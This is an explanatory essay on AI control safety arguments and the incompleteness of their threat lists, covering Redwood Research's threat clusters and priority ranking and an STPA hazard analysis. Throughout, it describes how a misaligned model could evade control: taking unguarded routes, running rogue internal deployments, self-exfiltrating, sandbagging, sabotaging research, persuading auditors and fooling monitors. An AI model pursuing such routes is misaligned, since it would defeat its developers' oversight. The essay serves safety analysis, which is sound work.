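# Completeness of the Threat List in AI Control Safety Arguments

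## What a control argument claims and how an incomplete threat list weakens it

AI control is the branch of AI safety concerned with using an AI system safely even if it is working against the people who run it. A developer that relies on control starts by assuming that its model has bad aims, rather than trying to show that they are good, and argues that monitoring, restricted permissions and other safeguards would keep the model from doing serious harm. "Serious harm" is too vague to test, so someone has to write down what the safeguards must prevent, such as the model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to an outside computer or quietly sabotaging the safety research it helps with. These outcomes and the ways the model might bring them about make up the threat list, and the control argument covers only what is on it.

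### Safety cases and control arguments

A control argument is part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. Its objectives define "safe enough", its arguments connect the evidence to the objectives, and its scope states the conditions under which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof because the reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe. The method was developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s had cast doubt on the older practice of approving a design because it followed prescribed rules. The paper acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work and that critics say they give false assurance, though most practitioners think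 well of them.

AI developers have begun to use the term "safety case". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had already introduced.

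*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments a developer could make into four kinds and illustrates them with reasons to believe that a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or a person who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security firm may vouch that the diamond is secure (deference).

Inability and control arguments are easy to confuse because both are used to show that a model couldn't cause harm. But an inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, including one with no safeguards, while a control argument holds only where the safeguards are in place. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this distinction to a company that buys a model to build into its own product. The company gets the model without the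 developer's oversight, so a control argument made for the developer's setting does not carry over to the buyer's.

In Clymer and colleagues' version of a control argument, the developer assumes that some of its AI systems and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A red team, people assigned to defeat the safeguards, lists the strategies that these bad actors might try. For each strategy, the team devises a proxy task, a harmless task that any system able to carry out the strategy could also do. The team then trains the model on this task in case the model is hiding its ability. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that the model cannot carry out the strategy.

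That conclusion also depends on the premise that the red team finds strategies about as well as the model and its users do. The paper acknowledges that "Red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors" and requires only that the team be "sufficiently competitive". For moderately capable models, the team may meet that standard because it knows how the countermeasures work, can make repeated attempts, and can use AI help. For models whose work people can no longer reliably check, Clymer and colleagues doubt that developers could justify the premise, because such a model might produce evasion plans that the team never considered. The argument assumes the model will use its best strategy, but the tests cover only the strategies on the red team's list. Any strategy that the model could find but the team did not list adds to the unlisted risk.

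### From "no catastrophe" to named outcomes

The list enters the safety case early. Clymer and colleagues modelled their framework on failure modes and effects analysis, a procedure in which engineers go through a machine part by part, ask how each part could fail and trace what would follow. The framework has six steps:

1. Define the "macrosystem" (all the AI models, the surrounding software and the people who supervise them) and the decision at hand, such as opening it to 1,000 test users.
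2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for instance that outsiders cannot steal the weights without help from the AI.
4. Split the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one agent and the model that monitors it.
5. Identify the ways in which each subsystem could reach an unacceptable outcome on its own, and argue that the probability is acceptably low.
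6. Do the same for subsystems acting together, for example many agents that launch cyberattacks at the same moment so that at least one gets through.

In step 2 the developer replaces "the system won't cause a catastrophe" with narrower claims, such as "the weights will not leave the company's servers" and "the systems will not develop weapons of mass destruction", which it can then break down further. This helps because a security team can test whether weights can leave a server, but nobody can test for "no catastrophe". However, the replacement is valid only if every possible catastrophe would involve at least one of the named outcomes. The four later steps don't check this, because they deal only with the named outcomes.

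Clymer and colleagues recognize this weakness and cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who complained that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice the gaps. They propose that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, which the evaluators would weigh alongside the developer's safety case.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind attach the same importance to this step, writing in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that "defining undesired outcomes is crucial for establishing a control safety case". They make the task easier by aiming to avoid catastrophes, a narrower goal than building AI that is beneficial in general, and by favouring training targets with a safety margin, such as a model that consults a human when it is uncertain. They still call defining these outcomes challenging.

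Threats outside the chosen scope are also left off the list. Shah and colleagues divide AI risk into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that arise from many people, organisations and AI systems interacting, with no single one at fault). They set mistakes and structural risks aside, and note that the four areas overlap and don't cover every risk. That seems a reasonable way to organise a research programme, but a narrow list is more of a concern in a safety case, where a reader may mistake it for a promise of broader safety.

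Reviewers can't check a threat list for omissions without knowing which harms it is meant to cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) illustrates the problem with an inability case, but it also applies to control arguments. The case concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro and scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Its top-level claim was about "severe harm" but did not define the term, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether harm from a person misusing a scheming model was in scope.

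There is also no standard list of threats. In an older industry, a structured hazard analysis would supply one, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds it still unclear which hazardous events a safety case for frontier AI should identify.

### Three levels of omission

A threat list has three nested levels: unacceptable outcomes, the pathways that lead to each outcome, and the attack routes, which are the specific ways of carrying out each pathway. The list can omit something at any level.

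A threat list might include theft of model weights and help with bioweapons but omit disruption of the financial system. Nobody would then design safeguards for that outcome or look for pathways to it, and the red team would not try to cause it.

A pathway is missing when the threat list includes an outcome but omits a whole course of events that could lead to it. In the case of stolen weights, a developer may have thought hard about a model that copies itself out over the network but never about one that finds a human accomplice. Shah and colleagues mention this possibility, a misaligned system that recruits a malicious actor to get its weights out, as a harm that belongs to two of their risk areas.

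A threat list can also omit an attack route, which is a smaller gap. In one row of an illustrative table by Clymer and colleagues, the outcome is that AI systems steal the weights of other, more powerful systems. The strategy is to gain unauthorised access to the company's servers over the network, and the proxy task is to spot weaknesses in a login system when given the relevant information. A model could fail that task and still get into the servers with a password that an employee had left in a shared document.

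How much an omission matters depends on whether the list is missing an attack route, a pathway or an outcome. A safeguard built for a pathway, such as a monitor on every login, may catch an attack route that nobody thought of, and a red team told to get into the servers by any means has a fair chance of finding the route. Missing pathways are harder to find, which is why the choice of the nine pathways in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report matters so much to its argument. Missing outcomes are probably the hardest to find, since a red team works towards the outcomes that the developer gave it. Even for attack routes, a clean test result is limited evidence. Shah and colleagues warn that there may always be an unknown attack method that would have exposed a flaw the testers missed.

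### A bound on the total risk

A short inequality shows how much an omission can cost. Let L₁ to Lₙ stand for the events in which the model brings about each of the n listed outcomes by a listed route. Let U stand for the event in which it brings about something unacceptable in any other way, whether an outcome that is not on the list or a listed outcome by an unlisted pathway or route. Then:

P(any unacceptable outcome) ≤ P(L₁) + P(L₂) + … + P(Lₙ) + P(U)

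The total is at most the sum because the sum counts a case more than once when several of the events happen together. The inequality holds whether or not the events are independent.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are five listed outcomes at 0.1% each and that the unlisted risk is 2%. The bound on total risk is then 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%. If the developer improves its safeguards and cuts each listed risk tenfold, to 0.01%, the bound falls only to 2.05%. That is an 18% reduction in the bound from a 90% reduction in the listed risk. Eliminating the listed risks entirely would still leave 2%, whereas halving the unlisted risk and keeping each listed risk at 0.1% would lower the bound to 1.5%. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable threshold. After the tenfold reduction, the developer could truthfully report a combined listed risk of 0.05%, half that threshold, even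 though the bound on total risk was about twenty times the threshold.

The idea comes from reliability engineering. Probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method for spacecraft and nuclear plants, adds up the chances of the accidents that analysts have thought of. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add a branch for unknown causes. On the assumption that known and unknown causes are independent, they get

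P(total) = P(known) + P(unknown) − P(known) × P(unknown)

which for the first set of figures above comes to 2.49%, almost the same as the bound. They also define a completeness factor, the share of the total risk that the analysis has found. In the example it starts at about 20% and drops to about 2.4% after the tenfold improvement. The better the listed defences become, the smaller the share of the remaining danger that the list describes.

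The history of engineering suggests that an unlisted risk four times the size of the listed risk is a plausible example. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares predicted with actual risk in several industries. Just before the Space Shuttle's 25th flight, which ended in the Challenger disaster, the actual risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed analysis would have predicted at the time. The example has the same ratio of total to listed risk. For nuclear reactors, the first full-scale study predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, but three have occurred in about 15,000, which is four times the predicted rate (ten times, counting only the early years). These ratios include dangers that engineers knew about but underrated, so they overstate strictly unlisted risk.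 They also come from machines, and AI systems may well behave differently.

Estimating the unlisted risk of a particular system is harder. Everett and Dezfuli start with a belief about the total risk, based on the record of similar systems, and infer the unlisted part from it. Launch vehicles have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so an analysis that puts a new design's failure rate below one in 500 has probably missed some causes of failure. Frontier AI has no comparable record of attempted sabotage from which to estimate the total.

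The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats incompleteness as a separate kind of uncertainty from uncertainty about parameters and models, and its guidance on dealing with it includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action. An NRC draft counts as incompleteness both phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts have recognised but have no agreed method for assessing. A threat list can therefore be incomplete in effect even when it includes a threat, if analysts have no agreed way to assess that threat.

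### Random failure and an adversary's choice

Monitoring and correction have worked well for machines. In the four launch programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the probability of loss typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each hidden cause as soon as it became apparent. Repairs and redesigns can go wrong. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the Shuttle's external tank, more debris struck the orbiter and the risk of losing the crew rose by about 80%. But safety improvements elsewhere on the Shuttle did not cause the foam to come loose.

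An adversary does respond in that way. Shah and colleagues say that standard safety engineering can drastically reduce risk where there is no adversary, as with honest mistakes, but that in misalignment the AI is itself the adversary. Failure modes and effects analysis, the template for the six steps, deals with parts that break. Everett and Dezfuli justify their independence assumption by saying that engineers understand the known causes well, so the unknown ones are probably unrelated to them. If a model is choosing how to cause harm, the known and unknown causes are related, because the route it takes depends on which routes the developer has guarded.

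A second invented example shows the difference. There is a 12% chance that a model makes a single attempt to cause an unacceptable outcome. It has six possible routes, five of which are on the threat list. At first, an attempt by any route has a 50% chance of success. The developer then strengthens the defenses on the five listed routes until attempts by those routes have a 5% chance of success.

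| | Listed risk | Unlisted risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| After, if the model picks a route at random | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| After, if the model picks the weakest route | 0% | 6% | 6% |

The work removes three-quarters of the risk from a model that picks its route at random, but none from a model that picks the weakest route. The safety case would still look better than before, because all of the second model's risk would have moved to the one route the developer is not measuring.

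The figure of 2.05% in the earlier example was therefore too optimistic. It was calculated with the unlisted risk fixed at 2% while the listed defences improved, which is right for a faulty valve but doubtful for an adversary. If the unlisted risk rose by more than 0.45 percentage points in response, the bound would be higher than before the defences were improved.

Can the true total rise as well? In the table it does not, because all the routes were equally good at the start. It could rise if the strengthened routes were ones on which the developer would probably have caught the model. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer that withdraws all its AI systems after the first attempt it catches. A catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches one, and if attempts are independent the chance of that is

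P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose that each attempt on a well-watched route has a 1% chance of success and a 30% chance of detection. The formula gives about 3%. On an unwatched route, where success and detection each have a 1% chance, it gives 50%. A model that switches to the unwatched route becomes much more dangerous without becoming more capable. The developer's estimate would not reflect this, because the developer measures both probabilities by running the strategies it has listed. Clymer and colleagues add that real attempts are not independent, because a model that makes an undetected attempt may learn something about the safeguards.

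The argument assumes that the model knows which routes the developer has guarded and has thought of the one left open. A model that knows less will behave more like the random picker, so evidence that the model plans poorly would support the developer's case. Some safeguards also work without a full list of routes. OpenAI describes network barriers that cut a whole training cluster off from the internet, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. If such a barrier holds, it also blocks routes to the outside that nobody listed. It helps much less when the list omits an outcome, because a model without internet access can still sabotage the research its developer has asked it to do.

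## Redwood Research's classification and ranking of threats

A developer could try to avoid gaps in its threat list by dividing all possible catastrophes into classes instead of collecting threats one at a time. If every catastrophe has to fall into one of the classes, no class can be missing. Redwood Research, a research group that works on AI control, has published two such classifications. The second includes a ranking of which threats to work on first.

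### Catastrophes with and without a rogue deployment

In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024), Buck Shlegeris sorts catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, which he defines as a deployment of the model without the developer's safety measures. He uses "catastrophe" to mean an unacceptable end result, such as an AI amassing power or starting a war. A model that escapes from the datacentre has not yet caused a catastrophe in this sense, but its escape makes one more likely and harder to prevent.

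A catastrophe with a rogue deployment happens in two steps. Something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place, so that the model starts running without them, and the unguarded model then causes the catastrophe. In a catastrophe without a rogue deployment, the measures operate throughout but fail to stop the harm in time. Shlegeris proposes a safety case with two matching parts. One part argues that the AI won't directly cause a catastrophe while the measures are in place, and the other that no rogue deployment will begin while they are in place. As a bound on the risk, this gives:

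P(catastrophe) ≤ P(rogue deployment) + P(catastrophe without a rogue deployment)

The bound is cautious because it counts every rogue deployment as a catastrophe. It also has no separate term for unlisted risk, since the two classes cover all threats.

Shlegeris chose this division because he thinks it is much easier for an AI to start a rogue deployment than to cause a catastrophe. Unless an AI is far more capable than people, it would need to take many suspicious actions to gain global power, and each one gives the safeguards a chance to catch it. A monitor with a 1% chance of noticing each suspicious action, independently of the others, would catch a plan of 500 actions more than 99% of the time, but a plan of five actions only about 5% of the time. Starting a rogue deployment is more like the plan of five actions. Shlegeris thinks a model with access to its own weights might do it in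 twenty lines of code and could then take the other actions unwatched.

He also gives two ways he might be wrong. A few actions might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the best candidate he has heard of is sabotaging a successor model's alignment (how well its aims match what its developer intends). Or the developer might be unable to use its many chances, for instance if it has promised customers so much privacy that it can't spot repeated attempts. The example's assumption of independence may also fail. If the AI found an input that made the monitor approve everything, 500 actions would be no easier to catch than five.

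Rogue deployments can be internal, in the developer's own datacentre, or external, on hardware the developer doesn't control. Either AIs or people can start them. A table in *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* crosses three classes of catastrophe (no rogue deployment, internal and external) with three attackers (a scheming AI, a rogue insider and an outsider), and Shlegeris comments on all nine combinations. A grid like this helps reveal omissions because empty cells are easy to see, but this one has no column for attackers who work together, although Shlegeris includes them in his list of attackers. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a human accomplice, which would belong in such a column.

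### Three clusters of threats

Safety measures can also be partly absent, as when an AI weakens its monitor without switching it off. Such a deployment isn't clearly rogue. In Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt deals with such cases by treating rogue deployments as part of a broader cluster. He considers only threats that come from misaligned AI and could plausibly increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

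His first cluster is violations of internal security invariants. An invariant is a well-defined security property that the company needs to maintain, such as having a monitor watch every AI agent used inside the company. Internal and external rogue deployments violate invariants. An agent also violates one if it gains permissions it shouldn't have or interferes with experiments outside its assigned work.

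The second cluster is sabotaging work relevant to AI risk. A developer may use AI agents to do safety research, secure its computers or train the next model. An agent could do this work badly on purpose, or steer it towards a result of its own choosing, without violating any invariant.

The third cluster is harm through side effects, by which Greenblatt means any mechanism other than sabotaging the work. An agent might persuade employees to disregard safety concerns, or earn money outside the company and use it to fund harmful projects. Threats in different clusters can make each other worse. For example, sabotaged security work makes later security failures more likely.

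### Exhaustive classes and missing attack routes

Two yes-or-no questions produce these clusters. A threat belongs in the first cluster if the AI violates an internal security invariant. Otherwise, it belongs in the second if the AI causes the harm by sabotaging its work, and in the third if not. The scheme is exhaustive because even a threat that nobody has thought of must have an answer to each question.

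That kind of completeness is easy to get. Dividing catastrophes into those that begin on a Tuesday and those that begin on any other day is exhaustive too, and it wouldn't help anyone design a safeguard. Greenblatt's questions are more useful because different answers call for different safeguards. But a developer can't show that a cluster is safe without looking inside it. To argue that a rogue deployment is unlikely, for instance, it has to name the ways in which one could start. If R₁ to Rₖ are the ways on its list, then:

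P(rogue deployment) ≤ P(R₁) + … + P(Rₖ) + P(any other way)

The last term here includes the unlisted risk, which had no term of its own in the two-part bound. Dividing threats by yes-or-no questions rules out a missing class, but it doesn't identify or count the attack routes within each class. In a later forum discussion, a researcher reported finding another way to set up a rogue deployment about a year after trying to catalogue them, and concluded that rogue internal deployment has many important subcategories.

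Even the guarantee about classes depends on how the classes are worded. The second cluster covers sabotage of work relevant to AI risk, while the third covers mechanisms other than sabotaging work. An agent that sabotaged a hospital's software would fit neither description. This isn't a problem for Greenblatt, who is concerned only with existential risk, because any work whose sabotage would increase that risk is relevant by definition. A developer whose safety case also covers smaller disasters would have to reword the second question or accept a gap.

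The first question also depends on a list, because the company has to decide which properties count as invariants. Greenblatt's examples of violations include large training runs that nobody has declared as such. If a company had no rule about these, an agent that started one would fall into the second or third cluster. Greenblatt thinks slower checks may be acceptable for those clusters, so the threat would still be classified but might get the wrong safeguards.

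For some threats, the questions have no clear answer. Greenblatt calls his clusters "somewhat fuzzy and overlapping" and gives the example of an AI stealing algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods a company uses to build its models. He puts this theft in the first cluster but considers it less central because it isn't about the constraints on how AI systems run. He adds that it could sometimes look more like sabotage or a side effect.

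When categories overlap, the same theft may be counted twice, which makes the estimate more cautious but leaves no gap in the bound. The practical danger is that two teams each assume the other is dealing with the theft. Shlegeris observes that people often leave rogue deployments to the security staff and direct catastrophes to the safety staff, and argues that the safety staff should take responsibility for both, at least for AI control.

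### The seven priorities

Greenblatt's ranking is a list of what a developer should work on, with the most important item first.

| Rank | Priority | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent or catch rogue internal deployments | In the worst case, the AI controls the company's core operations |
| 2 | Get useful, unsabotaged work from AIs that may be misaligned | Sabotage interferes with efforts to reduce all the other risks |
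| 3 | Prevent or catch other security failures, including self-exfiltration | An escaped model would probably have less computing power and no privileged access |
| 4 | Prevent substantial manipulation and persuasion | Diffuse influence could slip past reasonable checks, but Greenblatt is not very worried about the forms that would |
| 5 | Reduce sandbagging on capability tests and manipulation of experiments | Greenblatt gives no separate reason |
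| 6 | Get useful, unsabotaged work on tasks that are very hard to check | This would help, but it may be much more difficult and his minimal plan does not need it |
| 7 | Prevent egregious large-scale side effects, such as terrorism and hacking of outsiders | Reasonable monitoring probably makes this easy |

Under the "minimal plan", developers use controlled AIs to help build an AI they can trust that is just capable enough to replace human researchers, and then hand over to it. The plan also determines the order within the second priority. Easy-to-check safety research comes first, because the plan is most likely to fail if the successor is not aligned. Next is a broader range of software work that people can check fairly well, including security improvements, for which Greenblatt thinks labour is less of a bottleneck. Partly checkable work outside software, such as defence against biological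 attacks, comes last.

The ranking combines how bad a threat is with how hard it is to prevent, so it does not order threats by severity alone. Terrorism ranks seventh because Greenblatt expects developers to catch it easily, and it would have to move up if he were wrong.

Sandbagging's fifth place is harder to explain. A model that deliberately failed Clymer and colleagues' proxy tasks would undermine their control argument. They take precautions against this, but a developer that depends on capability tests might still reasonably rank sandbagging higher.

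Unlike the three clusters, the seven priorities are not exhaustive. Greenblatt's examples for the third cluster include an AI that makes money and uses it to fund harmful projects. If it did this quietly, it would neither manipulate anyone nor cause an egregious side effect, so it has no obvious place in the ranking. A developer that used the ranking as its threat list would therefore lose the clusters' guarantee that every threat is covered.

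Greenblatt ranked the seven threats by judgement. He calls the order rough, gives no probabilities for the threats and cites no experiments or incident counts to support it. Other lists use more explicit criteria, such as frequency and complexity in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report or risk tolerance in a hazard analysis of a control safety case. Judgement may have been the best basis available in March 2025, when developers had little record of AIs attempting any of these things. But experts who disagree about the order have no obvious way to settle it.

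### Rogue internal deployment and self-exfiltration

Greenblatt's most detailed argument is for the top-ranked threat. He imagines an AI that uses a large share of the company's computing power, perhaps 25%, without anyone noticing, and can tamper with any code running in the datacentre. It could use the computing power to do its own AI research, develop weapons and work out better plans for gaining power. Its access to the code would also let it interfere with training runs and safety experiments, so that the company's researchers could no longer trust their results.

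A model that copies itself to an outside server would probably fall behind other actors with similar models and more computing power, and have no privileged access to the company's systems. Greenblatt still considers self-exfiltration dangerous because an escaped model might ally itself with a government that has plenty of computing power but couldn't steal the model, or might be lethal on its own if attack turns out to be much easier than defence. An escape matters less if the weights are already public or many groups have stolen them.

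Shlegeris also suspects that rogue internal deployment is the bigger problem, mainly because he is optimistic about simple ways to prevent the theft of weights. A limit on uploads from the datacentre might be enough to reveal that weights are leaving, but a model that runs inside the datacentre doesn't need to send its weights anywhere. But a rogue internal deployment is easier to end, because the developer knows where its datacentre is and can shut it down.

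Greenblatt's comparison is somewhat uneven because he compares the most severe kind of rogue internal deployment with the probable form of self-exfiltration. He thinks the severe kind is most plausible once AIs do most AI research by themselves and people have much less idea of what is going on, and he calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear". Shlegeris describes a much smaller kind, which uses ten GPUs (the chips that run AI models) for one hour. That would give a model no great advantage in computing power over one that had escaped, but he thinks it could be enough for thousands of unrestricted actions, which the model could use to look for a way to set up something longer-lasting. Rogue internal deployment is also a less remote possibility than when he and Greenblatt wrote, because Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*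 (2026) reports early signs that current models could launch persistent rogue internal deployments.

### How willingness to pause changes the order

The ranking assumes a developer that is willing and able to pause for about six months to reduce the risk from misalignment. Greenblatt calls this a rushed but reasonable developer, a term from *Ten people on the inside* (2025), in which Shlegeris applies it to companies that are relatively reasonable but in too much of a hurry to implement safeguards carefully. The order of the top three priorities changes if the developer is more or less willing to pause.

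| Willingness to pause | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than six months | Useful work | Rogue internal deployment | Self-exfiltration |
| About six months | Rogue internal deployment | Useful work | Self-exfiltration |
| More than five years | Rogue internal deployment | Self-exfiltration | Useful work |

At the low end, useful work comes first because preventing rogue internal deployments might be infeasible. At the high end, Greenblatt would "potentially" move self-exfiltration up to second place. An escaped model could make a pause unworkable, since the developer would stop while the copy carried on. This matters less for a developer that was never going to pause for long. Even at the high end, he would prioritize any AI work that helps prevent self-exfiltration.

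None of these changes comes from the model itself. Two companies can have different top-priority threats for the same model, so a developer can't adopt the ranking without checking that its own willingness to pause matches what the ranking assumes.

The ranking is also not a guide to what a safety case may leave out. *Ten people on the inside* distinguishes the rushed developer from one cautious enough to make safety cases. Shlegeris takes this standard to mean a chance below 1% that the developer's AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and below 5% if the model tries hard to subvert the safeguards. Greenblatt's advice is for a company that will probably fall short of this standard and has to choose where to spend its effort. Such a company can reasonably lower the priority of a threat that it can't prevent, but in a safety case that threat would be one of the main risks to report.

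### Concentrated and non-concentrated failures

Greenblatt also separates threats by how many actions they require. A failure is concentrated if the AI can cause it in a small number of actions, and non-concentrated if the AI has to misbehave in many. Most violations of security invariants are concentrated, while most sabotage and most side effects are not. He describes the distinction as a spectrum. He expects that developers could often adapt safeguards against concentrated failures to non-concentrated ones.

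When a few actions could cause severe harm, a developer sometimes has to block suspicious actions until someone has reviewed them. The reviewers must work quickly to avoid delaying important projects, and the developer must be good at picking out the few actions that most need review. When harm builds up over many actions, it may be acceptable to review them afterward. The most disruptive checks therefore apply to the first cluster, which contains the top-ranked threat. But self-exfiltration is in the same cluster and ranks only third, so whether a threat takes few or many actions affects the choice of safeguard more than it affects the threat's rank.

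Greenblatt allows for two exceptions outside the first cluster. One is the use of AI in extremely urgent and sensitive operations, such as fighting a war with AI-controlled robots, which he expects to be a small part of AI use if it happens at all. The other is critical outputs, in which a small amount of sabotage could do serious damage. He thinks developers could easily identify these rare outputs and review them more closely. In effect, they would need a second list, of critical outputs, which could also be incomplete.

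A reader's comment on Redwood Research's post questions whether a failure that takes only a few actions always has to be blocked immediately. The reader's first example is a single batch of training data that could make the next generation of models misaligned, but the developer would have plenty of time to find the problem before using the data. The second is dangerously insecure code that rarely runs.

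The objection seems right. The number of actions affects how easily a spot check could miss them, while the delay before the harm determines how long reviewers have. A batch of training data needs thorough but not immediate review. Greenblatt's exception for critical outputs would provide thorough review only if someone had recognised the batch as critical. This case is also close to the example of a catastrophe in few actions that Shlegeris found most convincing, and it requires no rogue deployment. A developer that reserved its closest review for violations of security invariants could miss it.

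## A hazard analysis of a control safety case

A developer could use a hazard analysis to find the attack routes inside Redwood Research's classes. In a hazard analysis, analysts work through a description of the system and ask how each part could contribute to harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies one such method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to a published control safety case. A team at MIT developed STPA and first used it in aerospace. In a talk, *STPA & AI Control* (2025), Mylius presented STPA as a way for a developer to be confident that its safety case covers everything important.

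AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but Mylius found no systematic procedure in the frameworks. He argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. A developer that follows a systematic procedure may still miss some risks.

Failure modes and effects analysis starts with parts that break, while STPA attributes harm to inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm as intended when nobody is on duty to read it.

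### From losses to a diagram

The safety case is *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025) by Korbak, Clymer and colleagues. As Mylius describes it, the case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent runs experiments that involve secret code, reads and writes files in a local repository, and uses a web browser. Nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, and the threat is that it will send the code out of the company.

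An STPA analyst begins by naming the losses, which correspond to the unacceptable outcomes of a control argument. Mylius lists six for the company: loss of intellectual property, lower research productivity, a damaged reputation, financial loss, legal violations and loss of operating capacity. The analyst then names the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Mylius concentrates on the hazard that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders, which could cause the first loss. Negating this hazard gives a constraint that the system must maintain: the agent must not transmit such data.

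In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. Mylius's diagram has 14 entities, including the user, the untrusted agent, two AI monitors, a human auditor, an automated code review and the blue team (the staff who maintain the safeguards). Arrows between them show control actions (commands or requests) and feedback. "Control" has a wider meaning here than in AI control, since even the agent's request for a file counts as a control action. Mylius places the internet outside the system and leaves out the red team's work, because he analyses only what happens after deployment.

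### Four questions about each control action

The third step is to ask whether each control action could lead to a hazard in any of four ways. One control action available to the blue team is shutting down the deployment.

| What if the action is... | Mylius's answer for the shutdown |
|---|---|
| not taken? | The blue team leaves the agent running when it exfiltrates data |
| taken wrongly? | The blue team shuts the agent down when it has exfiltrated nothing |
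| taken at the wrong time? | The blue team delays the shutdown after an exfiltration attempt |
| stopped too soon or applied for too long? | The blue team keeps the agent shut down after it has investigated and dealt with the problem |

Wrongful and overlong shutdowns mainly cost the company research time. Mylius follows the delayed shutdown, which he links to 12 of his 18 hazards.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for reasons the unsafe action might occur. In Mylius's scenario, the blue team has noticed the attempt, but the company is under competitive pressure to finish high-priority research, and the team believes closer monitoring will be enough. Security staff don't have the authority to insist on a shutdown when research leaders resist, and the people who decide underestimate how harmful a theft would be compared with a delay. As a result, the agent keeps running and steals the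 code.

Nothing technical failed in this scenario. The monitoring worked, and the shutdown command would presumably have worked if anyone had given it. A red team that tested only whether the monitor detects an attempt would have reported success.

Analysts then turn the causes into safety requirements. Mylius doesn't write one for this scenario, but an obvious candidate is a rule that lets security staff shut the agent down without research management's agreement.

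### What the analysis covered and added

Mylius wanted to demonstrate the method, so he narrowed the analysis at each step.

| Item | Number listed | Number followed further |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | 6 | 1 |
| Hazards | 18, of which he prints 4 | 1 |
| Control actions | At least 24, judging by the numbering | 4 |
| Unsafe control actions | 15 printed, with no overall total | 4 |
| Loss scenarios | 4 printed, one for each unsafe action | 4 |

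He chose the four unsafe control actions to show a range of causes and doesn't claim they are the most important. Besides the delayed shutdown, the other three are a memory reset that fails because of a software bug, an audit in which the agent has persuaded the auditor to approve a malicious solution, and the agent's use of stored files to carry information past a reset.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. His scenarios include technical, human and organisational causes, and some require both a technical cause and a human or organisational one. In the persuaded auditor scenario, for example, the agent must have a way to reach the auditor, and the auditor must be open to persuasion.

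But this is weak evidence that STPA does better than brainstorming, because nobody asked a second group to brainstorm about the same scenario. Mylius compares his results with the safety case sketch, which he acknowledges was not meant to be exhaustive. Experienced staff might well have thought of commercial pressure without a diagram. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods could find the same causes. He recommends a pilot in which one or two people at an AI company would apply STPA to a single threat model, compare the results with the hazards the company already knows about, and record the cost.

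Some evidence comes from other fields. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if engineers had done it at the start. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes a more direct comparison. Two researchers analysed over-the-air software updates for vehicles with STPA-Sec, a security version of STPA, and with a rival method called CHASSIS. STPA-Sec identified more hazards, but CHASSIS was better suited to analysing the life cycle of information. Both results are encouraging, though neither concerns an AI agent that might be working against its developer.

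### Completeness relative to the diagram

Engineers have long worried that a hazard analysis might miss something. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that they often use guide phrases, such as "stuck open" for a valve, to prompt ideas. STPA's four questions serve the same purpose for control actions. Mylius's diagram has at least 24 control actions, so the questions produce about a hundred prompts, and an analyst who works through them all won't overlook any action in the diagram.

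The analyst still has to think of the answers. They could ask how the agent's request for a file could cause harm and still not realise that the agent could use files to preserve information through a memory reset.

Mylius also describes how to build a safety case from the results. The developer argues that the system is safe because it prevents every loss, and that it prevents each loss because it prevents the hazards that could lead to that loss. The argument continues in this way down to the loss scenarios and the evidence that safeguards address them. Mylius says a developer can use this pattern to build confidence that it has missed no causal factor. But the argument needs a complete list at every level, and the lists come from different sources.

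| Level | Where the items come from | What could be missing |
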